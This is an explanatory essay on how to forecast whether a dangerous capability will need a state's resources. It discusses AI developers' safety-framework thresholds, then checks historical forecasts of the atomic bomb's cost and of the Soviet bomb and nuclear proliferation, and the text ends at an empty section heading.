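# Predicting whether a dangerous capability will need the resources of a state

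## What "state-level resources" means and how a forecast of it can be checked

State-level resources are money, staff, industry, time and legal freedom on a scale that normally only a government commands. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous technology that has stayed with governments since its invention. Other dangerous technologies started with governments and later became cheap enough for a company, a criminal group or one person with a computer. If a capability needs state-level resources, there are a limited number of governments to watch and bargain with, whereas a capability that doesn't need them could appear almost anywhere.

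Governments and AI companies need to know early whether a dangerous capability will require a state's resources, because a safeguard takes time to build and its design depends on whom it must stop. They often have to choose before they know. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", based on a few days of tests and the judgement of experts. By 18 August, it was describing stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It did not conclude until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit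 them without a person guiding each step.

The developer of such a model partly controls who can misuse it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that misuse for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is true of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but much less so of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the person running it can remove the safeguards.

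Since 1939, experts have forecast whether dangerous capabilities would need the resources of a state. Their forecasts have covered fission weapons, code-breaking, DNA synthesis and cyberweapons, and much of what happened next is public. Judging these forecasts requires defining a few terms.

### Tiers and barriers

An actor tier is a class of possible users, ranked by resources: an individual, a small group, a company, a criminal organisation or a state. The ranking is rough because a very large company can outspend many governments. Such a company still has to obey the law where it operates, so the definition of state-level resources should include legal freedom. Ranking actors by resources dates back to at least 1996, when a group of cryptographers drew up a table of code-breakers by budget.

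A resource barrier is whatever keeps a capability out of reach of a lower tier. It may be money, materials, equipment, skilled people, time or secrecy. Secrecy is a barrier because governments may have classified part of the knowledge, and because people whose project is illegal have to keep it hidden for as long as it lasts.

For the same capability, some of these barriers can be low and others very high. One example is performing a late Beethoven string quartet in public to a professional standard. The score is out of copyright and free, a shop will rent out the instruments, and a church hall costs little for an evening, so any school could manage the money, materials and equipment. Finding the players is much harder, because each needs to have practised since childhood. A manual wouldn't spare a beginner those years, because most of what the players have is tacit knowledge, which is practical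 skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A rich patron can get round this by hiring an existing quartet. If no quartet will take the job, more money doesn't help much, and the patron must wait ten years or more for new players to train.

An actor has to clear every barrier, so a single one can decide the tier. Let *r* be what a capability requires at a given barrier and *c* what an actor can supply. The capability is within reach only if *c* is at least as large as *r* at every barrier. A forecaster who sees one price fall, however fast, therefore learns nothing about the tier unless that price was what held people back. Money complicates this because it can buy several of the other resources, though on worse terms for an actor who has to hide what the purchase is for.

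### The first builder and those who follow

First-build cost is what the first successful developer spends, including on failed approaches. Follower cost is what a later developer spends once the capability is known to be possible. The follower can skip the failed approaches, read what the first developer published, hire people it trained and buy from suppliers that did not exist before. Just knowing that the capability is possible also makes it easier to persuade funders.

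Doing something first can cost far more than repeating it later. The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA for the first time, cost about 2.7 billion dollars in 1991 prices and finished in 2003. By the end of 2015, a laboratory could produce a good draft of one person's genome for about 1,500 dollars, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. This comparison somewhat overstates the fall in cost, since the project's budget covered much more than reading that one genome. Still, a 1990 forecast that reading a human genome would cost billions of dollars would have been about right for the first genome but more than a million times too high for one read in 2015.

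Most of that fall came from better machines, and a laboratory that had set out to repeat the work in 2004 would still have paid millions, so an estimate of follower cost needs a date. Forecasters also have to specify which of the two costs they mean. First-build cost affects whether anyone will develop a capability at all and who gets there first, while follower cost affects who else will have it ten years later. The latter is usually what people mean when they ask whether something will stay with states.

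### Three checks on a forecast

Forecasters get their numbers in several ways. A bottom-up estimate works out the cost of each part of a project and combines the costs. Trend extrapolation assumes that a past rate of change in price or performance will continue. Expert elicitation is a structured survey that asks specialists for probabilities or quantities. Some surveys also ask superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Many of the answers are conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that some other event has happened and can't be checked if that event never happens.

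A forecast made by any method can be checked by measuring the factor by which its cost estimate was off and seeing whether the predicted actor tier and date were right.

For cost, the measure is the actual cost divided by the forecast cost, with both in the same year's money and for the same kind of cost. A ratio works better than a difference because the sums run from thousands of dollars to billions. A ratio of 10 means the actual cost was ten times the forecast, and 0.1 means it was a tenth.

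The size of a forecast's error on cost doesn't determine whether it gets the tier right. Suppose, for illustration, that no company will put more than 100 million dollars into some project. A forecaster who predicts a cost of 5 billion when the true cost is 50 billion is off by a factor of ten but correctly predicts that only a state will pay. Another who predicts 150 million when the true cost is 75 million is off by only a factor of two but wrongly predicts that only a state will pay.

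The date check is tied to the cost check wherever prices fall steadily. If a cost halves every *T* years, an error by a factor *F* in the starting cost shifts the date at which it reaches a given budget by *T* × log₂ *F* years. An error by a factor of eight therefore shifts the date by six years if the cost halves every two years, but by eighteen months if it halves every six months. Where the cost barely changes, this conversion doesn't apply, and a small error in the cost can shift the date by decades.

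The tier check has a weakness that more data does not fully fix. A small group's success shows that the capability was within reach of small groups, but if no success is known, the barrier may have held, nobody may have tried, or somebody may have succeeded in secret. Governments have sometimes reduced this uncertainty with a demonstration exercise, an official test of how far a small team with limited resources gets. The team is not a real adversary, but the exercise ensures that at least one small group has tried.

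### What a wrong forecast costs

If experts believe that a capability requires a state's resources when a small group could manage it, safeguards will be missing when people need them. Some decisions made in the meantime also can't be undone, such as releasing an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall after thousands of people have copied it.

The opposite mistake does less harm at any one time, but the harm continues. Researchers who mean no harm lose access to tools and materials, defenders go without software that attackers would have struggled to use anyway, and officials who have raised one false alarm find it harder to raise the next. Precautions also use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That overhead may well be justified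 for Astra, but it would be wasted on a model that posed no such danger.

A simple calculation shows why many people prefer to err on the side of caution. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The safeguard is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so if the loss is ten thousand times the cost, any probability above one in ten thousand is enough. But someone can use the same calculation to justify nearly any restriction by making *L* large enough, so it matters a lot whether the estimate of *p* has any basis.

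In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case of a very large loss. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb requires fissile material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with simple, common materials. The weapon would be as destructive as it is in our history, but making it would no longer require resources that are hard to obtain. Deterrence between governments would not help much, because among billions of people a few would use the weapon regardless of the consequences to themselves, and a few would be enough to destroy city after city.

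Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in that position would probably not survive without much more intrusive policing and stronger global governance than any society has now. He grants that such powers bring their own dangers, including despotism. A reader can reject this remedy and still accept the point about luck. Nobody could say how hard a bomb would be to make until physicists had done the relevant work.

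### The tiers that AI companies plan for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds for their models and the safeguards that go with each threshold. These began as voluntary policies, but frameworks of this type have since served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI.

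Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is the most explicit about tiers. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns known kinds of weapon, and covers models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and the actor is a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this second threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists.

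This amounts to a claim about which barrier matters most. Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the "primary barrier" to novel weapons of this kind, so on its view a team that already has the millions mainly lacks the right expert. If another barrier matters more, a model could pass the threshold without changing who can build these weapons. The split between known and novel weapons also closely matches the split between follower cost and first-build cost.

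The tier affects how much protection Anthropic recommends. For the first threshold, it asks developers to guard against "opportunistic theft" of the model. For the second, it asks for security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For a further threshold, which covers AI that automates the work of large research teams, it asks for a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if its users are "backed by top-tier states".

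These tiers have changed. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chemical and biological thresholds of July 2026 do not mention state programmes, and Anthropic explains that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic threats. The change reflects which actors the company plans for and is not evidence that the weapons became cheaper.

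OpenAI's equivalent, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older, dating from 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach while publishing a separate document for regulators. The company was still judging Astra by it in September, although Constantin had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. It can reach "Critical" in either of two ways, one of which is enabling "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI also requires that any risk it tracks most closely be new, meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This comes close to requiring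 a forecast of tier and cost.

Both companies judge danger by uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system compared with the same person without it. Researchers measure uplift with trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. But the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has the tools of 2021, while Anthropic suggests, for novel weapons, a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same system could look more or less dangerous depending on the baseline year.

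For cyberattacks, OpenAI names no tier in its thresholds. It describes the targets and how little human help the model needs. This makes some sense, because if the model does the whole job, the need for skilled people is no longer much of a barrier, and the remaining barriers are access to the model and the price of running it. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lesser category that it studies but doesn't track as closely. The wording there includes help to someone who is "remaining undetected", which makes secrecy a factor.

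Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is built on Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The February 2025 version defined its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the help a model would give to an actor with few resources. Version 3.1 added a further set, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, in an update to an earlier post). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

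The weapons thresholds from Anthropic and OpenAI are incomplete as forecasts. They describe an actor, mostly by education, and only Anthropic's footnote mentions a budget. Neither company says when it expects a model to reach a threshold, though Anthropic has tried something close to that. An early version of its policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model six times larger in scale reached the next danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

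## Forecasts of what the first atomic bomb would cost, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom's nucleus, which releases energy. Within months several physicists were working out whether a bomb could use it. They had to guess the size of an industry that did not yet exist. Their guesses are fairly easy to check, because the US government later opened its accounts and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) compares many of the estimates with what happened. The sums that follow are not adjusted for inflation.

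### From tons to a pound or two

To estimate the cost of a bomb, a forecaster first had to know how much uranium it needed. Below a certain amount, called the critical mass, a chain reaction dies out. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons on more favourable assumptions. Either was far too heavy for a bomber of the time. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, also calculated a figure in tons that year. Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1.

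The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that the useful part of uranium was mainly uranium-235, a form that makes up only about 0.7% of the natural metal. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous work. In 1939 Bohr said that nobody could do it "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

Early in 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, another refugee in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235, if somebody could separate it. Perrin's figure of 44 tons was roughly 50,000 to 100,000 times larger. Part of the drop corrected a mistake, and the rest came from a change of material, which made the main difficulty purifying a little uranium rather than handling tons of it. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to find out whether a bomb was practical. In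 July 1941 the committee concluded that it was, though by then its members thought a bomb would need more than ten times as much material as Frisch and Peierls had estimated.

### Two uncertain numbers

The cost of the material for one bomb is a product:

cost per bomb = material needed per bomb × cost of producing each unit of material

Ord traces the extreme uncertainty of the early years to this multiplication. If a forecaster is wrong about the first number by a factor of *a* and about the second by a factor of *b*, both in the same direction, the cost estimate is wrong by a factor of *a* × *b*, so two tenfold errors make a hundredfold error. If the errors run in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the estimate may be close by luck.

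The critical mass was still highly uncertain in November 1941, when an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton gave a range whose top was fifty times its bottom, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The MAUD Committee (1941) conceded that even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of money and time to produce, so governments could not rely on a small trial and would have to pay for most of the industry before they learned whether the weapon worked.

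In December 1940 Franz Simon, a physicist at Oxford, made a bottom-up estimate that a separation plant would cost about £4 million, take 12 to 18 months to build and need 1,200 workers to run. His team had only laboratory experiments to go on. The British MAUD Committee raised the estimated cost to £5 million after taking advice from industry. It thought the process "does not appear unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering", and suggested that a little more development might make the plant somewhat cheaper.

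### The MAUD forecast and the outcome

At the wartime exchange rate of four dollars to the pound, £5 million was $20 million. The American plants for separating uranium cost at least $870 million to build, by Ord's reckoning from the official history. Dividing the actual cost by the forecast gives:

$870 million ÷ $20 million = 43.5

The forecast of running costs was worse. Ord puts the MAUD figure at $1.4 million per bomb and the American figure at about $97 million, roughly 70 times as much. Part of the gap arose because the Americans used five or six times as much material per bomb as the committee had expected, though some of that was a choice, as less would have worked. The remaining factor of about 12 to 14 came from underestimating the cost per kilogram.

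These ratios may understate the committee's error. Ord assumes the plant could supply ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee's own summary gives a figure of three a month. At the end of the war, the American plants were producing enough for one every two months. At three bombs a month, the committee's implied cost per bomb was even lower and its error larger.

In another respect they are too harsh. The committee priced a single plant using one method, which is closer to a follower cost than to a first-build cost. The $870 million covers several kinds of plant, which the Americans built at once in case some of them failed. But the extra plants explain only part of the gap. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the plant that used the committee's preferred method at $512 million by the end of 1945, and Ord attributes 89% of that to construction. So that plant alone,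 which did not do all the enrichment, came to about 23 times the forecast.

The committee predicted the bomb's explosive power much more accurately. According to Ord, it predicted an explosion with the energy of about 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released roughly four times that, about 13,000 tons. The committee's summary also gives a figure of 1,800 tons for destructive effect, about a seventh of the Hiroshima yield. The forecast had improved by April 1945, when Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, put each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons. The Hiroshima bomb fell within that range, and the Nagasaki bomb, at about 21,000 tons, was just above it.

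Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), an essay on a computer science blog, argues that the bomb was hard to build but that physicists could readily predict its power with pen and paper. This is broadly right for the years after 1940. Perrin had also used pen and paper, but such calculations became reliable only once physicists were considering the right material and had some measurements to put into the equations. They had no comparable theory for predicting the cost of the factories.

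### How the American estimates rose

American officials made their own forecasts and revised them as they learned more. All were too low.

| Date | Who made the forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Actual, to end of 1945 | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Building a uranium plant | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | Building uranium separation plants | $50–100 million | At least $870 million | About 9 to 17 |
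| September 1942 | US Army | Whole project | Under $100 million | $1.89 billion | At least 19 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Whole project | About $400 million | $1.89 billion | About 5 |

The September 1942 figure comes from the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who remembered it from just before he took charge of the Manhattan Project, as the American programme became known. Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) quotes the passage. Because the figure is a recollection, it deserves less weight than the others.

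The December estimate comes from the committee that oversaw the project, chaired by Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, gave two reasons why the figures had grown since June. Scientists had more than doubled their estimate of the material each bomb needed. The committee had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two within six months, but had dropped only one. Before construction had begun, the report put the cost of a single plant at $150 million, compared with the MAUD Committee's estimate of $20 million for a plant with the same daily output.

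Bush wrote that nobody could estimate the total "even approximately" because many factors were completely unknown. President Roosevelt approved about $500 million that month, according to Atomic Archive, and the project eventually spent nearly four times as much.

The forecasts of dates were far more accurate. Compton's committee expected bombs within three or four years, between late 1944 and late 1945, if the country made every possible effort. Bush's committee saw a good chance that regular production would begin by the middle of 1945. The first test was on 16 July 1945. The British had hoped to have the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, which was more than a year and a half too early. But they had warned that any delay in starting would push the date back by the same amount, and the Americans gave the project top priority only in September 1942, fourteen months after the MAUD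 report. With that delay added, the British date was about five months too early.

The dates were easier to predict partly because the budget was so flexible. Ord points out that managers could put more resources into either type of bomb if its timetable slipped. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* attributes most of the cost to the rush, because the project repeatedly paid for several approaches at once to save time. As evidence, the essay cites the lower cost of other countries' later programmes. This evidence is not conclusive, because those countries already knew that a bomb was possible. Still, the deadline is important to a cost forecast, and the MAUD estimate allowed little for the added cost of haste.

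### Bohr's factory

Bohr visited the Manhattan Project in 1943 and joked that he had been right. The plants were very large, and Atomic Archive compares the project's plant, payroll and labour force with those of the whole American car industry.

The project was small relative to the US economy, though. Ord estimates that spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced that year. The Congressional Research Service (2009) also puts the peak year at 0.4% of GDP, and at 1% of federal spending. Elsewhere Ord gives the peak as "about a two-thousandth of GDP", or 0.05%, which must be a slip, because that would be a little over $100 million, and the official history's monthly accounts show that the project spent $939 million in 1944.

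Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about 0.2% of the labour force, according to army records examined in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many workers stayed only a short time. Using an assumed average rate of turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or 0.9% of the labour force, had worked on the bomb at some point by August 1945. Neither count includes the staff of outside suppliers.

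Taken literally, Bohr's remark was too pessimistic by a factor of several hundred, but he was right that the obstacle was industrial. About two thirds of the money went on construction and only about 8% on scientific work. The budget understates how much the project depended on scientists, because they were cheap to employ but very scarce. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, and no government could have trained many more before the war ended.

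### Germany's judgement of the scale

German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and set up a military project immediately afterwards. In December 1942 Bush thought it quite possible that the Germans were six months to a year ahead, though he admitted he had almost no real information. They were well behind. An American team achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction that same month, and German scientists had still not managed one when Allied troops overran their laboratory in 1945.

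German physicists conveyed the size of the task to their government mainly as an estimate of time. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that they told him in the autumn of 1942 not to count on anything for three or four years, and that he then gave up on a bomb. Compton's committee had given Washington nearly the same estimate a year earlier. The two governments made opposite decisions because American leaders believed that a weapon ready in 1945 could still matter, while Speer wanted one sooner. Speer's account of his reasons calls for some caution, since he was writing long afterwards and wanted to repair his reputation.

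Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the German physicists, was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima. British intelligence secretly recorded him saying that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage to recommend employing 120,000 men on such a project. He was probably reacting to President Truman's announcement that day that the American project had employed 125,000 people at its peak, so his figure should not be treated as a German forecast.

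Ord suggests that governments had a more general reason to hold back, because they had to choose how much to spend without knowing how much was enough, and a government that spent too little lost its whole investment. Under those conditions a moderate programme can be the worst choice, yet Germany and Japan both chose one. Doubts about scale were probably not the only reason Germany held back, since Ord thinks slow progress in the laboratory may also have led the programme to lose its priority.

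### Whether the forecasts got the tier right

Everyone who forecast a bomb in these years correctly assumed that a government would build it, but they had hardly considered whether a company or private group could. They were trying to work out whether any state could finish a bomb during the war.

Barriers other than the forecast cost made the bomb a job for a state. Large industrial firms could raise $20 million in 1941, so on the MAUD report's price alone, a few of them might have been able to build it. But Bush reported that without the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff, it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production could begin. Only a government could grant that priority in wartime. Bush also asked the government to bear all its contractors' liabilities, because the hazards were unusual and unpredictable. When the project ran short of copper, the US Treasury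 lent it 15,000 tons of silver.

The errors in cost mattered more for predicting which states could build a bomb. On the MAUD figures, Britain could afford its own bomb while fighting a war. As the expected cost rose, this became unrealistic, and in August 1943 Britain merged its project into the American one. Five major powers worked on a bomb during the war, but only the United States finished one before the war ended. The Soviet Union followed in 1949.

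The low estimates also helped bring about the spending that proved them wrong. American leaders committed themselves partly because the MAUD report had convinced them that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. Nobody asked Roosevelt in 1941 to approve a project costing nearly $2 billion, because the estimate reached $400 million only after the work was under way, so it is impossible to know whether he would have agreed.

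## Forecasts of who could build the bomb after 1945

After Hiroshima, any country that wanted a bomb knew that one would work. American officials now needed to know how soon the Soviet Union would have its own. This question was narrower than those of 1941 because it concerned a single country and a weapon the United States had already built. Even so, the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came earlier than almost everyone had expected.

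### The Soviet bomb

Most of the forecasts below come from *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin. The October 1946 forecast comes from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's own account of its failure.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | How late that was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | General Groves | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years |
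| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 | 2 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years |
| October 1946 | US intelligence analysts | 1950 to 1953 | A few months to 4 years |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest | Nearly 3 years or more |
| September 1948 | CIA | Probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |

Groves told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. A month later he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that 20 was more likely. Compton added that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the American weapons, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come". Six years later he called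 this "a bad guess". Senator Arthur Vandenberg was one of the few people whose estimate was too short. He suggested "perhaps two years" in December 1945.

The CIA's 1948 memorandum, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. In September 1948 the most probable date was therefore nearly five years away, but the Soviet test came eleven months later. Steury notes that the estimates became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts worked on them. A report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test, was the last to give the same dates.

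According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, afterwards denied that the test had been a surprise and said the agency had been off by only a "few months". That understates the ten months between the test and the agency's earliest date, and leaves out the later date that the agency had called most probable.

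### Why the forecasts were late

Gordin found that the people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew that the United States and its allies had quietly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Uranium is fairly plentiful, but nobody had looked for it very hard before the war, and most experts thought it was rare. Control of the known supply therefore looked like a barrier the Soviets could not get past. The shortage slowed the Soviet project, but the Soviets found usable deposits at home and made do with much poorer ore.

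The CIA relied on the same barrier despite evidence against it. In 1947 it learned that a chemical works in East Germany was supplying a Soviet uranium plant on a scale that implied far more uranium than the known reserves could provide. Its analysts trusted the reserve figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys, and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly.

Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, because it left out the advantages of a follower: published information, spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work. But the American timetable turned out to be a good guide. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. Adding the time the Americans had then needed gave January 1950, four months after the real date.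 The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later, almost exactly the American interval. The analysts' mistakes were to assume too late a date for the reactor and to treat the result as an "absolute lower limit" when it was a reasonable central guess. Gordin points out that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, so followers seem to have saved less time than one might expect.

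Vague definitions made the forecasts look more reliable than they were. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a weapon or owning a stockpile, and most forecasters did not say which they meant. Several could agree on "five years" while disagreeing about nearly everything else. People who said five years in 1945 were also still saying five years in 1947 and 1949, which moved the predicted date later each time.

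Gordin's last explanation is that Groves knew roughly what a bomb required but underestimated what Stalin's dictatorship could supply. Groves judged that a country wrecked by war could not build a whole nuclear industry under normal circumstances. He was right about the obstacles, which slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Stalin was willing to take labour and materials from a poor civilian population, strip factories from occupied countries and search Central Asia for uranium, all at once. The physicists who said five or six years were partly lucky, since few of them had thought about the industrial problem as carefully as Groves had.

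### Kennedy's warning

After Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, forecasters began to ask how many other countries would follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also described a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons.

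Six states had the bomb in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having it. There were seven in 1975, if India's 1974 test counts, and there are nine today.

Kennedy had drawn on a secret study that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, gave him that February, according to Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara expected that eight more states might acquire the weapon by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so by then, though India and South Africa followed. He thought many others could come soon afterwards, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. His study also contained a country-by-country table, which treated ability and desire separately. These are the countries for which it gave a time to a first test, with the outcomes added:

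| Country | Estimated years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built a bomb in secret by 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No bomb |
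| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No bomb |
| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No bomb |

The motivation column was a better guide to who would build the bomb than how close a country was to a test. Of the three countries here with more than moderate motivation, two built the bomb, and the third, Egypt, was also the one that would find it hard, according to the study. Canada was closer to a test than any country except China and never built a weapon. Kennedy's totals make sense only if most countries that could build a bomb did so, which McNamara's table gave little reason to expect. The table was less useful for poorer countries, and it omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which both have the bomb today.

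### Countries that could have built a bomb and didn't

The expense of bombs does not seem to be the main reason for the low number, because the countries that stopped were on the whole richer than the ones that went ahead. Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons, while Pakistan and North Korea do. In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) counts at most 39 states that ever engaged in nuclear activities of possible military use. Of these, 28 gave up their ambitions or their weapons, and only ten ever built nuclear weapons.

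The forecasters of the early 1960s had few examples to learn from. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, quotes this in the magazine Asterisk and notes that only three countries had the bomb at the time. He concludes that the great majority of states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of building the bomb and decided not to.

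Cost and difficulty still had some influence. Pelopidas finds that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones and failed more often, even though the technology had spread. Robichaud thinks export controls and inspections made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. Governments imposed these obstacles on purpose, and a forecaster in 1963 would have had to predict them along with the price of equipment.

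Forecasts also became less accurate after a shock. In January 1966, US intelligence agencies judged that only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. This was nearly right, though India had already been working on one in secret for over a decade. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten possible new nuclear states. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since, and South Africa later dismantled its six. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of such forecasts since the start of the Cold War, found that most were too pessimistic, and that independent experts made this error more than intelligence agencies did.

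### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Kennedy presented his numbers as a conditional forecast. Asked about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, he said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". In a speech that June, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he again presented a test ban as a way to deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

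Pelopidas uses the term "self-denying prophecy" for a warning meant to prevent what it predicts. Such a warning is a conditional forecast, and if its audience acts on it, the condition no longer holds. The low number of nuclear states therefore does not prove that Kennedy was wrong about a world without treaties. It does not show that he was right either, though governments could easily read it that way and credit their policies with preventing a wave of new nuclear states. McNamara's memorandum was easier to check than the public version because, according to its title, it covered how the weapons would spread "with and without a Test Ban Agreement". At least one of those two forecasts could be compared with what happened.

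The effect of the treaties is hard to judge. In July 1963 the CIA expected a limited test ban to deter most countries politically and psychologically, but not China, France or Israel. Lavoy reports that the following year another intelligence committee doubted that the extra cost of testing underground would deter anyone. Robichaud compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and says the serious controls came after India's test.

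American promises to defend allies are another possible explanation, but Pelopidas gives counterexamples. Britain and France built bombs despite having such promises. Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions around 1970, even though its military position had become much worse and Moscow had not clearly promised to protect it.

In 1985, US intelligence analysts gave two reasons for the improvement. Countries had weaker incentives to build a bomb than people once thought, and most changes since then had increased the drawbacks of a weapon and reduced the expected gains. If the first reason is right, the forecasts of the 1960s would have been wrong even without new treaties. The second is consistent with the treaties having helped. Both are probably true, but overestimating how much countries wanted the bomb seems the larger error, because several countries on McNamara's list had shown little interest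 before any treaty existed.

### The fear of cheaper enrichment

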